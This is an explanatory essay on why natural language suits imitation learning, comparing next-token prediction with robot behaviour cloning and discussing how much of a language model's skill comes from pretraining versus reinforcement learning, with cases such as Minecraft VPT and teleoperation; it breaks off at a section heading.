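# Why natural language suits imitation learning unusually well

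## What does it mean to learn language by imitation?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, most of it by people, only to predict what comes next. With some further training, it can hold a conversation, explain a contract or write a working program. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that the techniques of modern AI mostly draw on the intelligence produced by training on prediction.

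Learning from what people wrote is a kind of imitation learning, which means learning what to do from records of someone else doing it, without a score for how well it went. Roboticists have used the method since at least the 1980s. ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau described in 1988, steered a vehicle by copying a human driver. As Sun and van der Schaar explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), the method is appealing partly because good driving is hard to write down as a formula for awarding points, while anyone who can drive can demonstrate it.

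People still train robots this way. In teleoperation, an operator steers a robot arm through a job such as pouring water while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes data factories full of people who do nothing else. Robots have become useful far more slowly than language models have, although the method is in principle the same. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), still lists generalisation, recovery from failure and reliable tracking of a task's progress among the fundamental challenges.

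### States, actions and policies

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes imitation learning in a form that covers driving, grasping and writing. A demonstrator works through *H* steps, where *H* is called the horizon. At each step, the demonstrator is in a state *x* and takes an action *a*. A policy, written π(*a* | *x*), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A transition function, which engineers call the dynamics of the environment, gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. For a driver, the state might be the car's speed and the view of the road, and the action might be a turn of the wheel. The dynamics would then be how the tyres, road surface and traffic determine where the car is a moment later.

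The learner receives a set of recorded runs, each a list of *H* states and the action that the demonstrator took in each state. There may be a reward, such as for arriving safely, but the learner never observes it. The learner aims to do about as well as the demonstrator, and Foster and colleagues do not assume that the demonstrator is especially good.

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to go about this. It turns imitation into ordinary supervised learning: the learner predicts an action from a recorded state, a program compares the prediction with the recorded action, and training adjusts the learner to shrink the difference. How to measure the difference is a matter of choice. The most basic version in the theoretical literature charges one point for a wrong action and nothing for a right one. Practitioners widely use log loss instead, which is minus the logarithm of the probability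 that the learner gave to the action actually taken:

loss = −ln π(*a* | *x*)

Log loss suits situations that have no single right action. Suppose drivers at a fork turn left 70% of the time. Under the one-point rule, the learner does best by always turning left, whereas under log loss it does best by matching the drivers, giving left a probability of 0.7 and right a probability of 0.3. A learner that gives the right turn almost no probability receives a very large penalty whenever a driver takes it.

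### Predicting text as behaviour cloning

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the scheme above, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The policy is the model, the horizon is the number of tokens in the passage, and the demonstrator is whoever wrote it. Foster and colleagues point out that, with these substitutions, log-loss behaviour cloning has the same formula as the standard objective of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), which also treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning, traces the objective to a 1951 paper by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory.

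For simplicity, we can treat each word and the full stop in "The soup is too hot." as one token. The model starts from "The" and makes five predictions. The probabilities here are made up for illustration.

| Text so far (state) | Next token (action) | Probability the model gave it | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | soup | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The soup | is | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| The soup is | too | 0.10 | 2.30 |
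| The soup is too | hot | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| The soup is too hot | . | 0.80 | 0.22 |

Thousands of words can follow "The", so the first prediction has the highest loss. The average loss over the five steps is 1.61. Raschka (2026) works through the same calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* to explain the figures that AI companies publish. Raising *e* to the power of the average gives the perplexity, which is 5 here. The model did as well overall as if it had picked at random among five equally likely tokens at every step.

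Training then adjusts the network to give more probability to the tokens people wrote. If the probability of "too" rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the loss at that step falls from 2.30 to 1.61. "The soup is cold" would also have been good English, but probability given to "cold" doesn't lower the loss here because the writer wrote "too". Averaged over many passages, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often writers continue in each way.

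In principle, imitating an essay one token at a time leaves nothing out. The five probabilities multiply to 0.00032, the probability the model gives to the whole continuation, and the five losses add up to minus the logarithm of that number. Lowering the total loss is therefore the same as making the whole passage more probable. Foster and colleagues note that a step-by-step policy can represent any distribution over passages, including one in which the last line depends on the first. A real network trained on finite data may not learn the right distribution.

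Developers also use log loss to track their own progress. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Using these data, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms per token, as in Raschka's account, the typical probability of the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. Raschka cautions that log loss measures prediction, not success at tasks, though the two have tracked each other remarkably well.

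Text prediction matches imitation slightly imperfectly. A robot usually learns from an operator carrying out a set task, whereas a language model learns from a corpus written by many people for their own reasons, and the policy it clones is a blend of all of theirs. During training, the model always predicts from recorded text, but in use it predicts increasingly from its own output, so one mistake can lead to others. Since at least 2010, theorists have studied how fast these errors can compound.

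### What happens after each action

The definitions already show that writing and moving have different dynamics. For text, the next state is the old text with the new token added to the end, so after "The soup is", the action "too" always produces "The soup is too". Sun and van der Schaar call these transitions "deterministic and known". All the randomness in the process therefore comes from the model's choice of token, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues observe in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). Nobody has to learn these dynamics, measure them or approximate them in a simulator.

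A text records both the actions and the states, because each action is a token and each state is the sequence of tokens before it. A single passage therefore yields many training examples with no extra work. The model can also see the whole state, as long as the passage fits within its context window, and the text doesn't change while the model computes.

A robot arm reaching for a cup has none of these advantages. Gao and colleagues describe a gripper that closes without securing the cup. The estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip may have been wrong for the shape, or the movement may have come too late, and it is impossible to tell which from the failure alone. A camera image shows the cup's outline but leaves its weight and friction uncertain. The command to close the gripper was the same as in a successful attempt, but the next state was different.

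Physics has equations for all of this, but engineers cannot solve them exactly for a real kitchen. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues judge a perfect simulator impractical in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025). Materials deform under pressure, friction varies with the speed at which surfaces slide, and a contact can stick, slip or separate. Joints have play, and parts wear. As the battery's voltage drops, the motors can deliver less torque, so the same command can produce a weaker movement. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes errors in geometry, which accurate modelling can often reduce, from errors in friction, contact and delay, which are harder to eliminate.

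Delay is a bigger problem for a robot than for a chatbot, because the scene can change while the robot computes its next movement. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports that π0, a robot control model with 3 billion parameters, is meant to issue a command every 20 milliseconds, but on a powerful graphics card the first part of its computation alone takes 46 milliseconds. A larger model, OpenVLA, took at least 321 milliseconds even after other researchers had optimised it for speed, which is long enough for sixteen commands at π0's rate. Black and colleagues partly solved the problem by having a robot compute its next batch of movements while it carried out the current one, holding fixed the movements that were certain to happen before the computation finished. The robot could then light a match despite delays of more than 300 milliseconds.

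Behaviour cloning does not use the dynamics during training, for robots or for text, because it only fits actions to states. The dynamics matter once the policy runs. If the same command can lead to several different outcomes, the demonstrations have to cover all of them, so the robot needs more examples for the same job. A theoretical result cited by Foster and colleagues lends this some support by showing that, in a simplified setting, knowing the dynamics reduces the number of demonstrations an imitator needs.

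Like text, board games have known dynamics, according to Sun and van der Schaar, who list the dynamics of robotics, locomotion and the video game StarCraft as unknown. Unknown dynamics make imitation harder but don't rule it out. In StarCraft, copying human players gave the AlphaStar system a useful start before it went on to learn by playing.

This simplicity also applies only to the text, not to its subject. Predicting the right next token in a physics solution takes some physics, even though adding that token to the text is trivial. Once a language model starts to run programs or answer a user over several turns, the next state is no longer just the earlier text plus the model's own token, because it also includes a reply that the model did not write. For that setting, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) replaces the fixed rule for the next state with a probabilistic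 one, as in robotics.

### Copying, trying and the candidate explanations

Pretraining is entirely imitation, because the model is trained to predict the next token of existing text, with log loss as the measure of error. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own text, which is then scored, for instance by running tests on a program it wrote. The training algorithm must determine which of the model's choices led to the score. Between these two stages, developers usually add supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy selected examples of good answers. Like pretraining, this is behaviour cloning, and it uses the same loss.

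Apart from its trivial dynamics, text has several features that might explain why copying has worked so well there.

- The record is the behaviour itself. A page contains the very actions that the writer took, whereas a film of someone's hands shows the movement and leaves out the commands that caused it.
- Writer and model act through the same symbols, so no difference between their bodies gets in the way.
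- People had already written a vast amount for purposes of their own, while someone has to produce most robot demonstrations deliberately.
- Tokens come from a fixed list, and the angle of a joint can take any value in a range.
- A wrong word costs little and later words can often repair it. A failed grasp, as Gao and colleagues point out, may damage the object or leave the robot where its plan no longer works.

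These explanations lead to different expectations. If quantity matters most, robots should catch up as recordings accumulate. If the missing commands or the consequences of errors matter more, more film of people at work will help much less. It may also be that imitation has little to do with the gap and movement is simply harder for machines than reasoning, roughly as Moravec's paradox holds.

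## How much of a language model's skill comes from copying text?

If a language model's skill doesn't come from copying text, it matters less which feature of text makes copying work so well. The models people use are trained with reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and developers now put a great deal of work into reinforcement learning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). An environment is a task with a way to score the result.

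In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes (2025) attributes nearly all of a language model's skill to imitation. Random output would almost never form part of a skilful plan, so when a model writes something that does, there must be a reason. Byrnes argues that, for current models, the reason is 99% that people would write the same thing in similar circumstances and 1% the training that came after pretraining.

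### An estimate in bits

Byrnes illustrates the claim with a request for a difficult mathematical proof, using numbers he calls "somewhat-made-up". The last column below converts them to bits, where each bit doubles the chance of success.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Random network, before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After reinforcement learning from human or AI ratings | 1% | 3.3 |
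| After reinforcement learning from answers a program can check | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies 156 bits and later training about 8, so pretraining supplies 95% of the total. That is close enough to Byrnes's 99% for a guess, but the percentage depends heavily on the starting point. A random network gives roughly equal probability to every token. If it chooses from 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular 500-token proof is about 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰. Measured from there, pretraining would supply about 8,300 bits and later training still only 8, although the models are the same. Most of those bits come from learning to write in words and symbols at all, so a model that wrote fluent but wrong proofs would already have gained nearly all of them.

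Bits are also a poor measure of usefulness. The last 8 bits raise the share of correct proofs from one in a thousand to nearly one in three, which is most of the difference between a useless tool and a useful one for someone who has to read the proofs.

Imitation has to come before reinforcement learning, unless someone can devise rewards for partial progress all the way from gibberish to proofs. Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward. A network making a billion attempts a second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10²⁶ by now, and with a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of success on each, it would almost certainly have failed every time. With a 0.1% chance, it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

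Byrnes also has an argument that doesn't rely on invented numbers. Training on ratings uses far less computing power than pretraining, and developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model's probabilities. Training on checkable answers uses more, but Byrnes understands that most of it goes on generating attempts and relatively little on changing the network. He therefore thinks of later training as favouring some patterns learned in pretraining over others, rather than building new ones. He adds that this could change if developers scaled up training on checkable answers enough.

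### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or select them?

If later training only selects, a pretrained model should be able to solve the same problems as its trained successor, given enough attempts. For a model that succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With Byrnes's numbers, the pretrained model would have a 63% chance of finding the proof in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. The fully trained model would have a 97% chance in ten attempts.

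Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave pretrained models and their reinforcement-trained versions the same problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and counted a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts was right. The trained versions did better with a single attempt, but as *k* rose into the tens and hundreds, the pretrained models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Training apparently made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but less likely to find some rarer solutions.

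Yue and colleagues read solutions to some of the hardest problems and found valid reasoning among them, so the model did not get all of its correct numerical answers by guessing, even with hundreds of attempts. Guessing also explains little of the result in programming, because code has to pass tests.

Byrnes cites this paper in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), along with two others that support the same conclusion. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) kept a pretrained model's weights fixed and changed only how they sampled text from it, favouring whole passages to which the model already gave high probability. The results nearly matched those of reinforcement learning on several mathematics, programming and science tests, and sometimes beat them. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff and colleagues adjusted the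 internal activity of pretrained models at about 12% of tokens, using a trained reasoning model to decide when. This closed as much as 91% of the gap between the pretrained and reasoning models on mathematics problems.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) got a different result with longer training. In *ProRL*, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model beat the starting model across a wide range of *k*, and it solved some kinds of problem that the starting model had failed at every attempt. After pretraining, however, the starting model had already learned to copy the written reasoning of a larger model that had itself undergone reinforcement learning.

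Neither result fully settles the matter, because an ability that never appears in a finite number of attempts may be rare rather than missing. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will fail all of 256 attempts about 97% of the time. Repeated selection can also produce what looks like a new ability. Suppose a proof needs three tricks, each of which the pretrained model finds once in a thousand tries. It would find all three together once in a billion tries. If training on easier problems raises the rate for each trick to one in two, the model would find the full proof once in eight tries. Every step of training selected something the model could already do, but sampling from the original model would almost never have produced the proof.

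The 2025 many-attempts experiments also used models that were small by leading companies' standards. One commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so papers from before that growth may not stay relevant for long.

### What the loss record shows

The pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 provide evidence from the largest models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. If two models have the same loss but different abilities, the difference must therefore come from something that happened after pretraining.

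Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, found several such cases. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
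| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to write out long reasoning before they answer. They scored 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5, a larger model without that training, had a lower loss but gained only 10 points. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet made smaller gains with nearly identical losses, scoring 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss sets a minimum for its capabilities but doesn't limit how far they can rise above it.

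Some of the 22 points may come from the extra computation o3 uses on each question. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, written reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within the same few months, so their effects are hard to separate. Progress sped up at about that time on Epoch AI's other measures, but not on an index built from WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on tasks of that kind. If so, the gains from reinforcement learning are less even across tasks than those from pretraining, which improves a model on whatever people write about.

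OpenAI's pretraining barely improved by this measure for nearly three years. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and GPT-5.2 was little different from GPT-4. Zvi Mowshowitz, of the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, infers in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

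This is compatible with Byrnes's estimate, because Byrnes measures from a random network and Mowshowitz from GPT-4, which had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Pretraining can account for most of a model's abilities even if reinforcement learning accounts for most of the abilities that last year's model lacked. Raschka similarly describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and later training as letting it access that knowledge.

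Cotra and Denain estimate that the much faster fall in pretraining loss began in February 2026. OpenAI has since reached losses below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses are in natural logarithms per token, GPT-3.5 predicted OpenAI's code as well as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the later model as well as someone choosing among 2.1. Such a small change can accompany a large difference in ability because the loss is averaged over every token. Much of any program is easy to predict, so the remaining improvement has to come from the tokens that take some understanding.

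The sharp bend may exaggerate how suddenly things changed. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so that two years of ordinary research took effect at once. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of held-out text, and that the figures may not correct for a change after GPT-4 in how its models divide text into tokens.

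Reinforcement learning also seems to have produced jumps in capability. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's rate of progress on the public capabilities index roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. One explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. By 2026 both kinds of training were improving at once, so we can no longer credit the gains between successive models to either one alone.

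### Can a copier go beyond the people it copied?

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks imitation is the wrong foundation for AI, despite what it has achieved. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. Because the model has no goal outside the text, he said, nothing that happens after it produces its output counts as success or failure, so it can't learn from the consequences. In his view, animals learn by trying things and seeing what follows, and hardly at all by copying examples of correct behaviour.

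Patel replied that imitation might give models a starting point from which to learn by experience, as they already do when they practise on mathematics problems with known answers. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, similarly wrote in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that evolution equips animals with a great deal before they learn anything, and that pretraining may be a crude substitute for this.

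Sutton's objection is correct about pretraining, where the log loss on a piece of medical advice is the same whether the advice cured the patient or killed them. It applies less well to a whole language model in 2026, since reinforcement learning does score results. But it raises a possibility that the division of credit leaves open, that imitation might give a model broad competence without taking it past the people it learned from.

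There is strong evidence that pretrained models are broadly competent. They solve hard math and programming problems if they get enough attempts, and relatively light further training makes them succeed often.

A language model can easily surpass the people it imitates in some ways. No single person has read as much of both law and chemistry. The model can also be more accurate than the people it learned from. Suppose 60% of writers answer a question correctly and the rest make assorted mistakes. A model that matches them will be right 60% of the time, but one that always gives its most probable answer will be right every time. Choosing the most probable answer removes the scattered mistakes without adding any knowledge, and when the most common answer is wrong, it makes the model less accurate.

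Byrnes argues that a system relying mainly on imitation will never get far beyond the text people have created. In the comments on his 2026 essay, he imagines sealing millions of language models inside a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented writing, science and industry with no outside source of training data. To do the same, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right to them, Byrnes expects that errors would build up until the project failed. Preventing this requires testing the ideas against results, which goes beyond imitation.

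The commenter who had questioned the older papers also challenged this, arguing that people invent things, so a model that imitated them perfectly would too, and a model that couldn't invent would be a poor imitator. Byrnes answered that models are good at imitating a person before or after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but not at imitating how the person learns in between in a way that carries over to a subject missing from the training data. The disagreement is partly about what the written record contains. If it preserves enough of how people come to understand something, a model could in principle copy that too.

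In 2026, language models proved mathematical results that no person had proved, which makes some of Byrnes's pessimism about going beyond human text look harder to maintain. This doesn't show that imitation was enough, because the models had also practised against answers that a program could check, and mathematics is unusually well suited to such checking. They also started from everything mathematicians had already written, rather than working for centuries in a sealed box.

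The contrast with robots is mostly about broad competence. Even a robot that was only as good as an ordinary person at clearing any kitchen table would be a great advance.

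## Why can writing be copied directly when a filmed movement cannot?

There is plenty of film of people clearing kitchen tables, but two obstacles make it hard for a robot to learn the job from film the way a language model learns to write, by predicting what comes next. First, film has no action labels, which are records of the commands that produced a movement, such as the signals to a person's muscles. Second, the demonstrator's body and senses differ from the learner's, a problem called embodiment mismatch. Even if someone had recorded a person's muscle signals, a robot with electric motors and a two-fingered gripper could not use them.

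Text avoids both obstacles. In 2022, when OpenAI announced a system that learned to play a video game from film, it noted that in language, the action labels are the next words in the sentence. A language model also acts by outputting words, so it doesn't have to adapt what it copies to a different body.

### How an observation becomes an action

If the next letter in a training text is "a", pretraining makes the model more likely to output "a" in the same context, with no conversion step in between. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". When a person hears someone say "a", their brain can learn to predict the sound, but to say it, the brain has to send commands to the tongue, lips and lungs. Byrnes sees no straightforward way to translate the predicted sound into those commands.

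Byrnes argues that people imitate one another because they want to, for reasons that ultimately come from the brain's own rewards. Someone who sees an admired friend skateboarding may take it up, but seeing a despised acquaintance do it makes them less likely to. No desire is involved when a pretrained model continues a text as its writer would. Byrnes suggests that "hallucination" is a reasonable word for the book titles such models invent, because they output what they expect to observe.

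Byrnes and a commenter disagreed about whether a mind would benefit from copying in this way. Byrnes imagined giving a clever person, Alice, a brain module that made her repeat by reflex whatever she had heard Bob say in the same situation. He expected it to hinder her understanding, since she may do better to ask Bob what he means. He thought being able to predict Bob would help her, but he doesn't count that as imitation. The commenter replied that people do learn by imitation, largely without noticing, and that language models improve at many kinds of tasks by training on arbitrary collections of code. On this view, it matters little whether a brain directly copies what it observes, as long as a learner can somehow use records of what people do.

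Byrnes is right that, outside text, a good prediction still has to be converted into an action. The commenter may also be right that the conversion is worth making. For robots, that depends on how much effort the conversion takes.

A learner can copy a record directly if its output has the same form as the record. When someone types "soup", the text doesn't record how their fingers moved. This doesn't matter for copying, because the keyboard has already turned the movements into letters, which are what a language model outputs. A robot arm learning handwriting from finished letters would need to work out the pen strokes. A video generator can copy film about as directly as a language model copies text, since it learns from images and produces images. However, it produces another film, not the movements needed to pick up a plate.

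### What actions are in a film?

Steinhardt and Evans, two AI researchers, illustrated the problem by printing a still from a movie and asking what actions the people in it were performing. They were mainly interested in working out people's preferences from their behaviour, but noted that a program that only imitates people also has to recognise their actions.

A longer example is a video of two co-pilots flying a plane. The frames show only part of the situation, and the film often jumps forward in time. One pilot may nudge the controls or nod to the other, and either could be the action that matters. Nobody has separated the states from the actions in the video. By contrast, a car fitted with sensors can record both the driver's situation and the signals from the steering wheel and brake.

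Steinhardt and Evans, writing before today's language models existed, listed history books alongside YouTube videos as material from which it is hard to infer actions. This is true of the actions that the books describe. An account of a difficult landing, for example, does not record how the pilot moved the controls. A language model avoids this problem by imitating the historian, whose action was to write the sentence. It learns to describe landings, which is a different skill from landing a plane.

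They expected records of computer use to be easier, because a program can store what was on the screen along with every click. Imitation from film did later work best in that area.

### Recording the action along with the picture

Teleoperation removes both obstacles, because the operator's controls produce the commands that the robot carries out. As Potter explains, the movements also match what the robot can do, because the robot itself made them. In one common arrangement, the operator moves one robot arm by hand and a second, identical arm follows.

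Teleoperation requires a robot and an operator for every minute of data. Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings are useful, partly because steering a robot is clumsy. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks (2025) quotes fellow roboticist Benjie Holson's list of the difficulties. The operator usually can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists or what its fingers touch, and can do little more with the fingers than open and close them. The recorded actions are correct, but the operator's limited touch and control severely restrict them. Holson guesses from videos that the movements are precise to within 1 to 3 cm, which is enough for folding towels, where it is easy to see whether the gripper has caught the cloth, but not for threading a needle.

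A handheld gripper lets people record movements without a robot. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues describe one called UMI in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*. It has two parallel jaws and tracks its own movement as a person carries it. Many robots have the same kind of jaws, so the mismatch is much smaller than with a bare hand. The robot's software still has to find arm movements that take its own gripper along the recorded path. Other groups have built exoskeletons and motion-capture gloves to do the same for robot hands with fingers. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's laboratory at MIT in which the wearer's fingers drive a robot hand fixed about 10 cm from their own. Touch sensors on the robot hand record contact, and the wearer feels some of the force through the joints.

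Kareer and colleagues object that all such devices get in the way of normal work. Someone cooking dinner with a gripper in each hand isn't cooking normally, and few people will do it for long. The equipment also doesn't help with existing film.

### Working out the missing actions

To use existing film, someone has to fill in the actions afterwards. OpenAI did this for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things in a world of blocks. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid people to play while a program recorded every keypress and mouse movement, which gave them 1,962 hours of labelled play. They used it to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers from video which keys the player pressed. They then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the internet and filtered out other game modes and images overlaid with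 logos or players' faces, which left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labelled all of it, and a second network learned to play from the labelled video by behaviour cloning.

The method depends on labelling being easier than playing. If *o*₁ to *o*ₙ are the frames of a video and *a*ₜ is the action at frame *t*, the two networks estimate different probabilities:

policy: π(*a*ₜ | *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ)

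inverse dynamics model: *p*(*a*ₜ | *o*₁, …, *o*ₙ)

During play, the policy has only the frames up to the moment it acts, while the labelling model also has the frames that follow. If a menu opens between one frame and the next, the player presumably pressed the key that opens it. To predict that keypress from the earlier frames alone, a network would have to infer what the player wanted to build.

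On recordings it had not trained on, the labelling model identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movements. It needed about a hundredth as much labelled data as a policy trained on the same recordings. Baker and colleagues later found that labelling more than 100 hours of play did little or nothing more to improve the policies trained on the model's labels. Labelling 100 hours would have cost about $2,000, whereas paying people to produce 70,000 labelled hours would have cost millions.

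The policy learned to cut down trees, saw the logs into planks and make the planks into a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 970 consecutive actions. A network pressing keys at random would almost never collect even one log, because that takes 60 attack commands in a row. If it had a one in two chance of choosing each command correctly, it would get all 60 about once in a billion billion attempts. In a comparison of policies trained on different amounts of play, only those trained on more than 5,000 hours made crafting tables.

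The policy still played poorly, making 0.19 crafting tables an hour compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Baker and colleagues then trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. After this training, it made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, compared with 12% for people given the same task. Reinforcement learning that started from a random network earned almost no reward. As with language models, imitation produced occasional successes that reinforcement learning could then make more frequent.

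Baker and colleagues also found that in Minecraft, log loss didn't consistently match how well the policy played. On the paid players' recordings, the loss began to rise after seven passes through the training data, but play did not get noticeably worse. Unlike developers of language models, the team couldn't rely on the loss to track progress and had to test the policy in the game, which slowed them down.

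Minecraft is a good test of the problem of missing action labels because the model used the same keys and mouse as the people in the videos, so there was no embodiment mismatch. In that setting, a hundred hours of labelled video were enough to make tens of thousands of unlabelled hours usable.

More recent systems extend the method from one game to computer use in general. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes how the company built FDM-1. It trained a labelling model on 40,000 hours of paid recordings, used it to label 11 million hours of screen video, and then trained FDM-1 on part of that video. Inferring actions from screen video is often simple, because a "K" on the screen almost certainly came from the K key. Copying text leaves no immediate trace, but the labelling model can infer it when the same text later appears elsewhere.

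Standard Intelligence compared policies trained on these inferred labels with policies trained on recorded ones. Those trained on inferred labels were better at hitting targets with the mouse and operating menus and buttons, but they improved more slowly at typing and verbal tasks, which the company attributes to labelling errors. After training on less than an hour of driving data, FDM-1 could also steer a real car around a block in San Francisco, though it still acted through a keyboard, using the arrow keys.

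Smaller projects have published similar labelling models. open-world-agents' *Generalist-IDM-1B* learned from 267 hours of play in 29 PC games. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* processes ten screenshots at a time, covering about two seconds, and outputs only the keypresses, clicks and cursor movements it can infer from them.

Hands are harder because much of what they do isn't visible. A hand holding an egg looks much the same whether the grip is safe or about to break the shell. Nobody has an equivalent of the paid players' recordings either, which would be thousands of hours of ordinary housework with the muscle commands attached. Roboticists therefore usually use the path of the hand instead of the commands. Software can estimate that path from film quite well, but it is the path of a human hand rather than a robot's.

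### The correspondence problem

Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn, who studied imitation in animals and machines, called the difficulty of copying a different body the correspondence problem. The imitator has to find actions its own body can perform that take it through a series of states corresponding to the demonstrator's. Someone has to decide what should correspond. Suppose a short robot watches a tall person take a jar from a high shelf. If it copies the angles of the person's joints, its hand ends up below the shelf. If it copies the position of the hand, it has to stretch in a way the person didn't. If only the result matters, it could fetch a stool. These choices don't arise for a language model, because outputting the same word reproduces both the action and its result.

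*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how Physical Intelligence, which develops the π series of robot models, tried its robots on household tasks that Holson had proposed as challenges. The robot could not turn a dress shirt right side out and hang it up because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve, and more film of people would not have changed that. Nor could it peel an orange without a metal tool. The shape of the gripper also made it hard to turn a sock inside out, but the robot learned to do it from about eight hours of data.

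Brooks argues that a hand's sense of touch matters as much as its shape. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment by the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she dropped and fumbled matches and took four times as long. Brooks was responding to companies such as Figure and Tesla, which planned to train humanoid robots largely from film of people working, and film does not record what people feel with their fingertips.

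Film leaves touch out of the state as well as the action. The person in the film tightens her grip because the match has begun to slip, but a learner that sees only the picture cannot tell why. Brooks also argues that learning from speech, pictures and text worked so well partly because engineers had spent a century or more finding ways to record and transmit them so that people elsewhere could still understand them, which nobody has done for touch.

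The argument casts more doubt on learning from film than on robots learning dexterous work at all. The woman eventually lit the match, using her eyes and the feeling in the rest of her hand. Brooks had cited Holson's tasks as a test of dexterity. A few months after his essay, Physical Intelligence reported first solutions to several of them, including using a key and washing a greasy pan, with robots that have nothing like a human sense of touch. The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average, so Brooks may still be right about what reliable work requires. But the company had collected data on the robots for these tasks, so the results don't show that a robot could have learned them by watching people.

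### Treating a person as another robot

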